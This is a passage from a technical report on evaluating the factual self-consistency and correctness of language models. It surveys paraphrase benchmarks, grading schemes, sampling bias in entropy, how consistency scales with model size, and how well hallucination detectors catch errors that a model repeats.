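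GPT-4 often declined to answer, which raises another scoring problem. Ten replies of "I don't know" all mean the same thing, so a simple calculation would give perfect agreement. Farquhar and colleagues instead assign maximum uncertainty when more than half the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available". An evaluation is clearer if it reports abstentions separately, calculates agreement only among the remaining answers, and states how many there are.

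### Rewordings that change the question

A rewording can add or remove information that affects the answer. In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) built a larger successor to ParaRel, with 1,526 wordings for 40 relations, written by GPT-3.5 and checked by people. They found that one of the original templates, "[X] plays [Y]", did not restrict Y to musical instruments. A model could complete "Miles Davis plays" with "jazz" and then answer "trumpet" when a rewording asks for the instrument. Both answers are right, but they would count as a disagreement. Human judges accepted 92% of the rewordings they saw from the new set, so it may still contain some that readers dispute.

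Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* that unnatural wordings in ParaRel, such as "died at Edinburgh", also affected consistency in every model they tested. They argue that a good model should cope with such small flaws. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict how the model will handle carelessly typed questions, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model has a stable answer should remove the awkward versions or report them separately.

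Hagström and colleagues also found conflicting entries in ParaRel's data. For example, the SNES-CD, a games console, appears once as a Sony product and once as a Nintendo product. They removed such duplicates and the whole "official language" relation, which left 21,830 of the original 23,097 facts.

### Answers that differ only in precision

ParaRel compares answers as exact text. As Hagström and colleagues point out, its options for birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland. If a model chooses Glasgow for one wording and Scotland for another, ParaRel therefore counts the two answers as inconsistent, even though they don't contradict each other.

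Mutual entailment has the same problem. "Glasgow" implies "Scotland", but "Scotland" doesn't imply "Glasgow", so this strict test puts them in different groups. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser rule, which counts two answers as matching if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would also match "1998" with "1 October 1998", which their strict test separated.

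Under the looser rule, the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a model answers "Glasgow", "Scotland" and "Edinburgh". "Scotland" is compatible with both cities, but the cities contradict each other. If the software starts with "Scotland" and compares each later answer with it, all three end up in one group. If it starts with "Glasgow", "Edinburgh" forms a second group. Comparing every pair avoids this, since two of the three pairs agree in any order. Asking for the required precision, for example "In which city was she born?", is simpler still.

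Scoring methods that ignore meaning can greatly exaggerate the effect of wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models school science questions in 12 wordings. With a conventional method that compares the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the meaning of Gemma 2's written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

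Hua and colleagues measured whether answers stayed right or wrong across different wordings of a question, not whether the answers stayed the same. In their human check of GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 88% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. That 88% would include a question that got 12 different wrong answers.

### Too few samples

A model that gives the same answer ten times may sometimes give a different one. If it does so 5% of the time, ten samples will all match in 60% of trials, and sixteen samples in 44%. The share of questions with complete agreement therefore falls as the number of samples per question rises, even if the model is unchanged.

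Entropy is biased in the same direction, because a small sample tends to miss rare answers and so makes the model look more consistent than it is. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) estimates the shortfall as (r − 1)/2n, where r is the number of possible meanings and n is the number of samples. With five possible meanings and ten samples, the shortfall is about 0.2. Pairwise agreement is noisy in small samples but doesn't have this bias, since its expected value is the same for any number of samples. It is therefore safer for comparing evaluations with different sample sizes.

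In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed the shortfall in five models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the entropy of 100 samples as the reference. They correct for it with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many meanings appear only once, the sample probably missed others. For the set with six identical answers and four that each appear only once, a standard correction of this type, which McCabe and colleagues refine, raises the entropy from 1.23 to 1.84. For the 7 to 3 split, where no answer appears only once, it raises the entropy only from 0.61 to 0.62.

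The refined version brought ten-sample estimates closer to the reference for all five models. But no correction removes the bias in every case because, as *SENECA* (2026) notes, entropy has no unbiased estimator in general. Corrections can also magnify grouping mistakes. If software wrongly separates one of ten matching answers, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, and the standard correction raises it to 0.53. If all ten answers match, the corrected entropy is still zero, so only more samples can reveal a rare alternative.

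## Grading correctness and reading the two scores together

To grade correctness, an evaluator needs a reference answer for each question and a rule for comparing the model's answers with it.

### Grading short answers

The grading scheme of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, is a good starting point. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. To grade a reply, a language model compares it with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades. The example replies below are to a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup.

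| Grade | Rule | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it | Wout Weghorst |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst |
| Not attempted | Neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it | I don't know |

Abstentions need their own grade because a reply that declines is neither a right answer nor a false statement. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and did not attempt the other 35.0%. Which model did better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per 100 questions and Claude −7.2. If a wrong answer loses p points, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds p/(1 +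 p), which is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9.

Some later tests add a grade for answers that are right but too vague. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) marks "25" as partially correct when the reference answer is 24.8. The same grade would suit the answer "Scotland" when the reference is Glasgow. The test's prompt also tells models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Such an instruction can change how often a model abstains, so every model in a comparison should get the same one.

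### Mistakes in the reference answers

Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of their questions and found real faults in 2.8% of them. Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed about others. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) provides a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, made partly because some of the original reference answers were wrong.

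If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, overall accuracy changes little, but the count of self-consistent errors can be badly distorted. Suppose a model gives the same right answer every time to 900 of 1,000 questions, and the same wrong answer every time to 30. The grader will also mark about 27 of the 900 as wrong, so nearly half of the apparent self-consistent errors will come from faulty reference answers. The grader can also make mistakes. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of AI agents, about 30% of the answers graded as consistently wrong were right but worded differently from the reference. Apparent self-consistent errors are therefore worth checking by hand before reporting how many there are.

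Graders that can see the reference answer are otherwise fairly reliable. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. Calderon and colleagues had two models from different developers grade 4,160 replies, and the verdicts matched for 98.2%. But two graders can agree and both be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. One of Calderon and colleagues' graders occasionally used its own knowledge as well as the reference answer, which could lead a grader to accept a false answer if it had learned the same falsehood.

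### Grading longer answers claim by claim

A biography can be mostly right and still contain a fabricated detail, so a single grade for the whole text is not very informative. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a finer method in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a different group checked each relevant statement against Wikipedia. A biography's score is its precision, meaning the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports.

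A system's score is the average precision over the biographies it writes, excluding requests it declines. Splitting sentences into individual facts mattered because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Current models do much better, but two patterns here are worth checking for in any model. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most common names in training text to 16% for the rarest, and all three systems were less accurate later in a biography than near its start.

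Human grading cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its estimates of a system's score were within two percentage points of the human result. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that makes the same three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

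Weighting every fact equally is a problem when scoring biographies of well-known people. A model can raise its precision by filling a biography with easy facts, such as nationality and profession, without getting the dissertation right. Omissions don't lower precision, so a model can also score well by writing very little.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In seven cases, annotators had to read the whole Wikipedia page to reach a verdict, often because the page did not mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. Three more were annotation mistakes, and in another case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. An evaluator looking for fabricated details should therefore separate claims that the source contradicts from those it omits.

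Short questions can't fully replace this work. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared models' answers to single questions with their answers to longer requests for the same facts. The results matched 73–78% of the time, mostly because the models answered incorrectly in both formats, and almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions.

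### Perfect agreement with one false claim

An invented example shows how the two scores can differ. Three models each write five biographies of the same well-known chemist. Every biography makes ten claims. The first nine are always the same and true, and the tenth is the title of the chemist's dissertation.

| Model | Dissertation title | Average agreement per claim | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
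| A | The same false title five times | 1.00 | 90% |
| B | Five different false titles | 0.90 | 90% |
| C | The true title five times | 1.00 | 100% |

Models A and B have the same precision, but only B's biographies disagree with each other. Models A and C have the same agreement, and a reader who had only their biographies could not tell which model had the title right.

Suppose the title in A's biographies were the real title of the chemist's dissertation, and the text of all the biographies stayed the same. A's precision would rise to 100% and C's would fall to 90%. All three agreement scores would stay the same, because agreement is calculated from the text alone.

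A different title would probably have led people to write different things about the chemist, and the models might have learned them. Agreement and correctness often go together because the training text links the facts to the models' answers. This link is weakest where the text is mistaken or says very little about the fact.

### How each score limits the other

Although the scores measure different things, they are not free to take any combination of values. Suppose a question has one right answer. The expected agreement C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the model's possible answers, and the accuracy A is the probability of the right one. Since A² is one of the terms in that sum, and no term is negative,

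C ≥ A², and therefore A ≤ √C.

If agreement is 0.25, accuracy can be at most 0.5. Accuracy of 0.9 requires agreement of at least 0.81. But agreement can be 1 even when accuracy is 0.

For a given accuracy, agreement is highest when all the wrong answers are the same, which gives C ≤ A² + (1 − A)².

| Accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 0 | 1 |
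| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An accuracy of 0.9 therefore determines agreement almost exactly, but an agreement of 0.82 could mean an accuracy of about 0.9 or anywhere from 0 to 0.1. High agreement on a single question means the model is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and we need the reference answer to tell which.

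For averages over many questions, A ≤ √C still holds, but the upper limit on agreement does not. Suppose a model has one fixed answer to each of 100 questions, and 60 are right. Its average agreement is 1 and its accuracy is 0.6. If it instead split its answers to every question 60–40 between the right answer and one wrong one, its accuracy would still be 0.6 but its agreement would be 0.52. The two averages should therefore come with a breakdown by question.

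The inequality is also a useful check on the scoring. Small samples can break it by chance. For example, two answers, one right and one wrong, give an agreement of 0 and an accuracy of 0.5. But if accuracy is 0.9 and agreement is only 0.5 over many samples, either the question has several right answers or the software is counting answers that mean the same thing as different.

### What repeated answers add

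Taking a vote among samples doesn't remove these limits. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the winning answer converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote of five samples is then right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 samples only about 2% of the time.

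In the same example, the right answer has a 92% chance of appearing at least once among five samples. Bay and Yearick examined 256 answers by a small Llama model to each of 500 mathematics problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but was the most common answer for only 45%. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that wrong answers outvoted a right one on 6.6% of problems when GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger model, gave nine answers per problem.

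*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that grades alone don't determine which answer wins the vote. If four of ten answers name the right city, that city wins when the other six all name different cities but loses when they all name the same wrong one. An evaluator should therefore record which answers match as well as each answer's grade.

Ten matching answers from one model can be much weaker evidence than ten matching answers from independent people. Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If ten people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. Now suppose a model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, and 70% of its answers to such questions are right. The odds that its ten matching answers are right are only 7 to 3, the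 same as for one answer. More samples give a more precise estimate of which answer the model favours, but they add no independent evidence about the fact.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how far such favoured wrong answers account for wrong majorities. They estimated each question's favoured wrong answers from some runs, then simulated independent draws to predict the agreement in another run. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement behind wrong majorities. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the study doesn't show whether the model or the procedure caused the difference.

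Letting a model reason before it answers can make its errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics set, the chance of a match was 51% with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting improved accuracy by about the same amount with or without reasoning. None of the questions asked for a simple fact about an entity, so the size of the effect may be different for such questions.

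### Agreement as a predictor of correctness

There is good evidence from questions about people that agreement does predict correctness in practice. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 wordings of the question. They took the people from Wikipedia's lists for France, Japan, Ethiopia and Portland, Oregon, and kept the temperature at or close to zero so that differences in the answers would come from the wording. GPT-4's dates were right 54.4% of the time overall, and 90.8% of the time when all 32 matched.

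A jump this large helps explain the view that consistency is almost the same as correctness. But Jacomy and Borra, who call the two scores "a priori independent", also tested models for which high agreement was a poor sign of correctness. Falcon-7B gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people, but only one of those dates was right. FLAN-T5 was perfectly consistent for four people and wrong about all of them. Averaged over all the models, agreement had a correlation of 0.72 with views of a person's Wikipedia page, although Falcon-7B was no more consistent about famous people than about others.

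Wei and colleagues found a similar relationship when they asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1. For every model, the more often its most frequent answer to a question came up, the more likely that answer was to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, so an answer that came up in 70 of 100 attempts was right about 70% of the time.

This match doesn't hold for all models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found it in models trained only on raw text, but not reliably in models further trained as assistants or when models wrote out their reasoning first.

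Agreement has been a much poorer guide to correctness on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers by GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the tests. But when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1's answers to the science questions were also more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's (0.89 against 0.82), but slightly less accurate. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which used financial questions, 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.80, and 77.7% of those were identical under every rewording.

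The mix of questions can explain much of this variation. Suppose a model gives consistent right answers to 95% of the questions whose answers it knows, and consistent wrong answers to 10% of the rest. The table shows this model's results on two invented sets of 1,000 questions.

| Facts the model knows | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Share of consistent answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
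| 800 | 760 | 20 | 97% |
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 70% |

A figure such as GPT-4's 90.8% therefore applies only to the questions it was measured on. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports a more extreme case. All four models it tested were right more often on tasks where they took similar steps on each attempt, but for three of them the relationship reversed on the hardest tasks. An evaluator can still use agreement to decide which answers to check first, but has to grade a sample of the consistent answers from the same set of questions to estimate how many are right.

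### Sorting questions by both scores

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) applied both scores to every question. They tested 16 models, from GPT-J to Llama 3, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The models have 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and are several generations old. For each question, Ganesh and colleagues made 10 to 50 versions of the prompt by shuffling the answer options, changing the worked examples or their order, or paraphrasing the text.

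A question's self-consistency is the pairwise agreement among the answers to these versions, and the threshold for a consistent answer is 0.8. With 20 versions, at most two answers can differ from the rest. Each question then falls into one of three classes.

| Class | Self-consistency | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic factuality | At least 0.8 | Right |
| Prompt-agnostic error | At least 0.8 | Wrong |
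| Randomness | Below 0.8 | Right or wrong |

This scheme counts an answer as random if it is right under the standard prompt but changes under others, so it counts fewer successes than accuracy does. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and Med-HALT, which has medical questions, typical accuracy was 25–30%, but models were consistently right on only 15–20% of questions. The models always had to choose an option, so the scheme has no class for abstentions. An evaluator who uses it for open-ended questions should add one.

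Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how consistently they answer. On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat was right 34.8% of the time and Llama 3 8B Instruct 34.6%, and neither figure changed much when the options were reordered. But Llama 2 changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions, compared with 31.0% for Llama 3.

These figures give a minimum for how often each model repeats the same wrong answer. Llama 3 gave the same answer every time on 69.0% of the questions. Its accuracy was 34.6%, so it can't have been right every time on more than 34.6% of the questions, and it must have given the same wrong answer every time on at least 34%. For Llama 2, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 5%. Comparing a model's answers with each other would therefore expose many more of Llama 2's errors, while a large share of Llama 3's could be found only by checking them against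 the answer key.

Some of the changes may come from a preference for a position in the list rather than uncertainty about medicine. A model that tends to pick the first option will change its answer when the options are reordered, and will look more consistent than it should when they are not. Ding found that position accounted for part of the agreement on his science questions, where the order was fixed.

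The kinds of error also differed between benchmarks, with many random errors on Med-HALT and mostly consistent ones on TruthfulQA. For example, when asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks. The reference answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier. Other consistent errors came from faulty questions, such as a Med-HALT question that asked for a diagnosis from an image the model never received.

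Ganesh and colleagues also claim that common hallucination detectors track consistency rather than correctness. They tested four detection scores on three benchmarks with 16 models. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, then of consistent and inconsistent ones, and checked whether the differences were significant across the models. The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was significant at the 5% level in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark.

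Correctness made a significant difference in six of the 12: three on Med-HALT, three on a Wikipedia benchmark called Wiki-FACTOR and none on TruthfulQA. Several detectors therefore did separate right answers from wrong ones, so the result supports the weaker claim that these detectors track consistency more reliably than correctness. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the scores may hide some of the detectors' predictive power. They also tested only basic detectors, and they implemented SelfCheckGPT by asking the model whether its answer is correct instead of comparing repeated samples.

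The last experiment tested *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues used a simple word-matching search over Wikipedia. It moved many questions into the consistently right class, but it also moved more questions from consistent errors to random answers than the other way around.

They traced much of this to the search, because rewording a question could change which document it retrieved. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, the retrieved document changed for 27% of the consistently right questions and 73% of the random ones. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the figures were 88% and 93%, so the explanation fits Wiki-FACTOR much better.

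A fall in self-consistency after adding retrieval can be good or bad. In one Wiki-FACTOR example, the model at first mostly chose a statement that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. For some rewordings of the question, retrieval returned a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model corrected its answer, so its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45 while its accuracy rose. In another example, self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.49, but the model had mostly been right before retrieval, and some of the retrieved documents were irrelevant to the question.

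## Comparing models of different sizes

A model's size is its number of parameters. Larger models usually answer more factual questions correctly, and they also tend to be more consistent, giving the same answer when asked again. They could be more consistent because they know more, since a model that has learned the right answer will usually keep giving it. To find out what else changes with size, an evaluator has to look separately at the questions each model still gets wrong.

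### Agreement and accuracy rising together

Hagström and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, on their cleaned version of ParaRel. The first three scores in the table are theirs, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Parameters | Pairs of wordings that agree | Right on the original wording | Right on every wording | Agreement on all other facts |
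|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 13 billion | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 30 billion | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 65 billion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

When a model gets a fact right on every wording, all its answers agree. The largest model did this for 43% of facts, which contribute 0.43 to its overall agreement of 0.71. The other 57% contribute the remaining 0.28, so their average agreement is 0.28/0.57, or 0.49. That figure barely changed as the models grew. Nearly all of the rise in overall agreement from 0.67 to 0.71 came from facts that the larger models got right on every wording.

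The gain was also small, at about one percentage point for each doubling in size. Differences between relations were much larger, with a standard deviation of 16 to 18 points for each model. An evaluator who tested two models on different relations could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Retrieval affected the scores more than model size did. Atlas, a retrieval-augmented model with only 330 million parameters, had an agreement of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.80 when given 20 Wikipedia passages for each question. The proportion of facts it got right on every wording was 0.42. Without the passages, the three scores fell to 0.60, 0.41 and 0.24.

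Atlas's developers did not train it to work without passages, so that comparison could exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. But T5-base, which they built Atlas from, scored about the same as Atlas did without passages. The passages came from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, which Hagström and colleagues chose to match the date of ParaRel's facts. Older or newer documents might produce a smaller gain.

Retrieval also raised agreement on the facts that Atlas got wrong on at least one wording, from 0.47 to 0.55 by the same calculation. Increasing the size of LLaMA did not raise agreement on such facts. Retrieval likely helped because Atlas's search tended to return similar passages for different wordings, so the model had similar text to work from even when it gave a wrong answer.

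### Agreement when several answers are right

Knowledge is hard to separate from consistency when each question has one right answer. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses number sequences with several correct continuations. For example, the sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3, but with 15 under another rule in the paper's set.

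One prompt asked the model for the next number in a sequence, and another asked for the rule, written as a line of code. Both prompts listed the possible rules. The two answers counted as consistent if the model's rule produced the original sequence followed by the model's number. All the models used greedy decoding.

| Model | Consistent | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 9% |
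| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% |

The chance figures show how often a model of the same accuracy would be consistent if it chose at random among the valid answers each time.

There is no single true answer, so the rise from 67% to 82% can't come from better knowledge of one. The information that both 15 and 19 are valid could still give a model no reason to prefer either. To be consistent, the model has to choose the same option in both prompts, because independent choices would often produce a number that conflicts with its rule.

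Better arithmetic could still explain part of the rise in consistency, since a rule that doesn't fit the sequence fails the test. On sequences with only one valid rule, text-davinci-003 found it 31% of the time and GPT-4 59%. The chance figures account for this, and they rose by only about 7 points while consistency rose by 15. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, and their post-training also differs, so the study shows a trend with capability rather than with size alone.

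A model could choose consistently without ruling out the alternatives. Bartsch and colleagues tested this on text-davinci-003, the only one of the three models whose probabilities were available, and found that the other valid continuations nearly always ranked above every invalid one. These alternatives didn't appear in the output because greedy decoding selects only the most probable token at each step.

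The result suggests that a more capable model might also consistently give one plausible dissertation title when it has not learned the true one. But number sequences are very different from dissertation titles, so we need evidence from wrong answers to factual questions.

### Scores that compare grades instead of answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They reworded questions from two factual tests and two mathematics tests. The rewordings were checked automatically, and people who checked a sample agreed with the automatic checks at least 92% of the time. The models answered without random sampling, so differences between answers came from the wording.

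The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings. On average over the four tests, larger models were more accurate and had lower mismatch rates. Letting the models write out long reasoning before answering also improved both scores, though many answers still changed with the wording. The table shows the results for SimpleQA's short factual questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

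| Parameters | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: mismatch | GSM8K: right | GSM8K: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 9.1% | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 21.8% | 83.1% | 11.4% |
| 4 billion | 1.7% | 20.3% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| 8 billion | 3.0% | 16.3% | 93.2% | 4.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.0% | 16.3% | 94.6% | 3.3% |
| 32 billion | 4.2% | 15.0% | 94.2% | 4.1% |

On SimpleQA, the smallest model looks the most stable, although it got no questions right. The factual scores compare only grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), so different wrong answers count as agreement, as they did for Hua and colleagues. Since the smallest model was never right, its grades could differ only if it answered wrongly one time and abstained another. The scores therefore can't show whether larger models repeat the same false answer more often.

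For the mathematics tests, Faghih and colleagues also compared the models' numerical answers, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This revealed variation that was not visible in the grades.

Another problem with comparing grades is that accuracy limits how often they can differ. If a model answers a question correctly on a share p of its wordings, two randomly chosen wordings receive different right-or-wrong grades with probability 2p(1 − p). Over a whole test with average accuracy A, this probability averages at most 2A(1 − A). On GSM8K, average accuracy across the wordings rose from 58.3% for the smallest model to 88.9% for the largest, so the maximum fell from 49% to 20%. The rise in accuracy alone may therefore explain part of the fall in mismatches.

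### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Tan and colleagues compared the answers themselves across nine models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. The models answered science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. A wrong greedy answer counted as self-consistent only if all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 matched its meaning. A language model graded the answers, and its grades differed from a human's in one of 300 cases.

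In both families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the errors that remained, as these invented results for 1,000 questions illustrate.

| Model | Right | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400 | 500 | 100 | 17% |
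| Medium | 650 | 250 | 100 | 29% |
| Large | 800 | 80 | 120 | 60% |

The large model makes a third as many errors as the small one, so it is the better source of answers, but its errors are harder to catch by asking the same question again. Repeated sampling could reveal 83% of the small model's errors but only 40% of the large model's.

A wrong answer can become a self-consistent error simply because the model gives it more often. If a model gives its favoured wrong answer with probability 0.90, all 15 samples match it 21% of the time, compared with 86% of the time at probability 0.99. Some self-consistent errors in larger models may therefore be errors that smaller models also made, but less consistently.

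The study does not fully isolate the effect of size. All nine models had been through post-training, which could itself make answers more uniform. Tan and colleagues also excluded refusals, so a model that declined many difficult questions would have had fewer errors of either kind.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, provide independent evidence from a different type of test. They asked each model four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test. They repeated each question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times. The table compares two Llama models at two temperatures.

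| Model | Temperature | Consistently right | Varying, right answer most common | Varying, other | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 7% | 14% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 21% | 29% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 78% | 2% | 4% | 16% |

The larger model was consistently wrong on slightly fewer questions than the smaller one at temperature 0.3, but on more than twice as many at temperature 1.0. At the higher temperature, the smaller model stopped repeating most of its errors, while the larger model's repeated errors hardly changed. So whether the number of repeated errors rises or falls with size can depend on the temperature, and the trend that Tan and colleagues found at 0.5 may not hold at other temperatures.

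Among questions where the right answer was not the most common one, the share with a consistent wrong answer rose from 61% to 95% at the lower temperature and from 19% to 80% at the higher one. The two models come from different releases of Llama, so they differ in more than size.

A larger model can also be consistently wrong more often than a smaller one from another family. Mixtral 8x7B, which Pinhanez and colleagues class as medium-sized, answered 99% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3. It was consistently wrong on 29%, compared with 22% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

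### Following the same questions across sizes

Totals don't show what happened to individual questions. In the invented example, self-consistent errors rose from 100 in the small model to 120 in the large one. The large model could have repeated all 100 errors and added 20, or it could have corrected 50 of them and settled on a wrong answer to 70 questions where the small model's answers had varied.

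An evaluator can tell these cases apart by recording each question's result for both models and counting how many questions change category. The wrong answers are also worth comparing. If two sizes of a model repeat the same false birthplace, they may have learned it from the same text, though a shared source is less likely if each repeats a different one.

If an evaluator tests each model on the entities it knows, the larger model's list will usually be longer and include more obscure names. Its scores could then be lower than the smaller model's even if it does better on every entity they share. It is fairer to compare the models on the entities that both know, and to report results on the other entities separately.

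### How well detectors catch repeated errors

Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing error detectors work on both kinds of error. For each model, they built one test set whose errors were all inconsistent and another whose errors were all self-consistent. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
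|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Cross-model probe | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Among detectors that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at finding inconsistent errors, but it did worse than guessing on self-consistent ones. If a repeated error has an entropy of zero, it can at best tie with a right answer when the two are ranked by entropy. A tie counts as half a success, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. Right answers that vary in meaning push the AUROC lower, because they rank as more suspect than the errors.

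In Tan and colleagues' tests of four models on two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The score can be slightly above 0.5 if the samples for some of these errors include a different answer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes as it processes the answer. The probe did better than the other detectors on self-consistent errors, but it still did worse on them than on inconsistent errors. This suggests that the model's internal state contains some information about whether a repeated answer is right, but not enough to identify every error.

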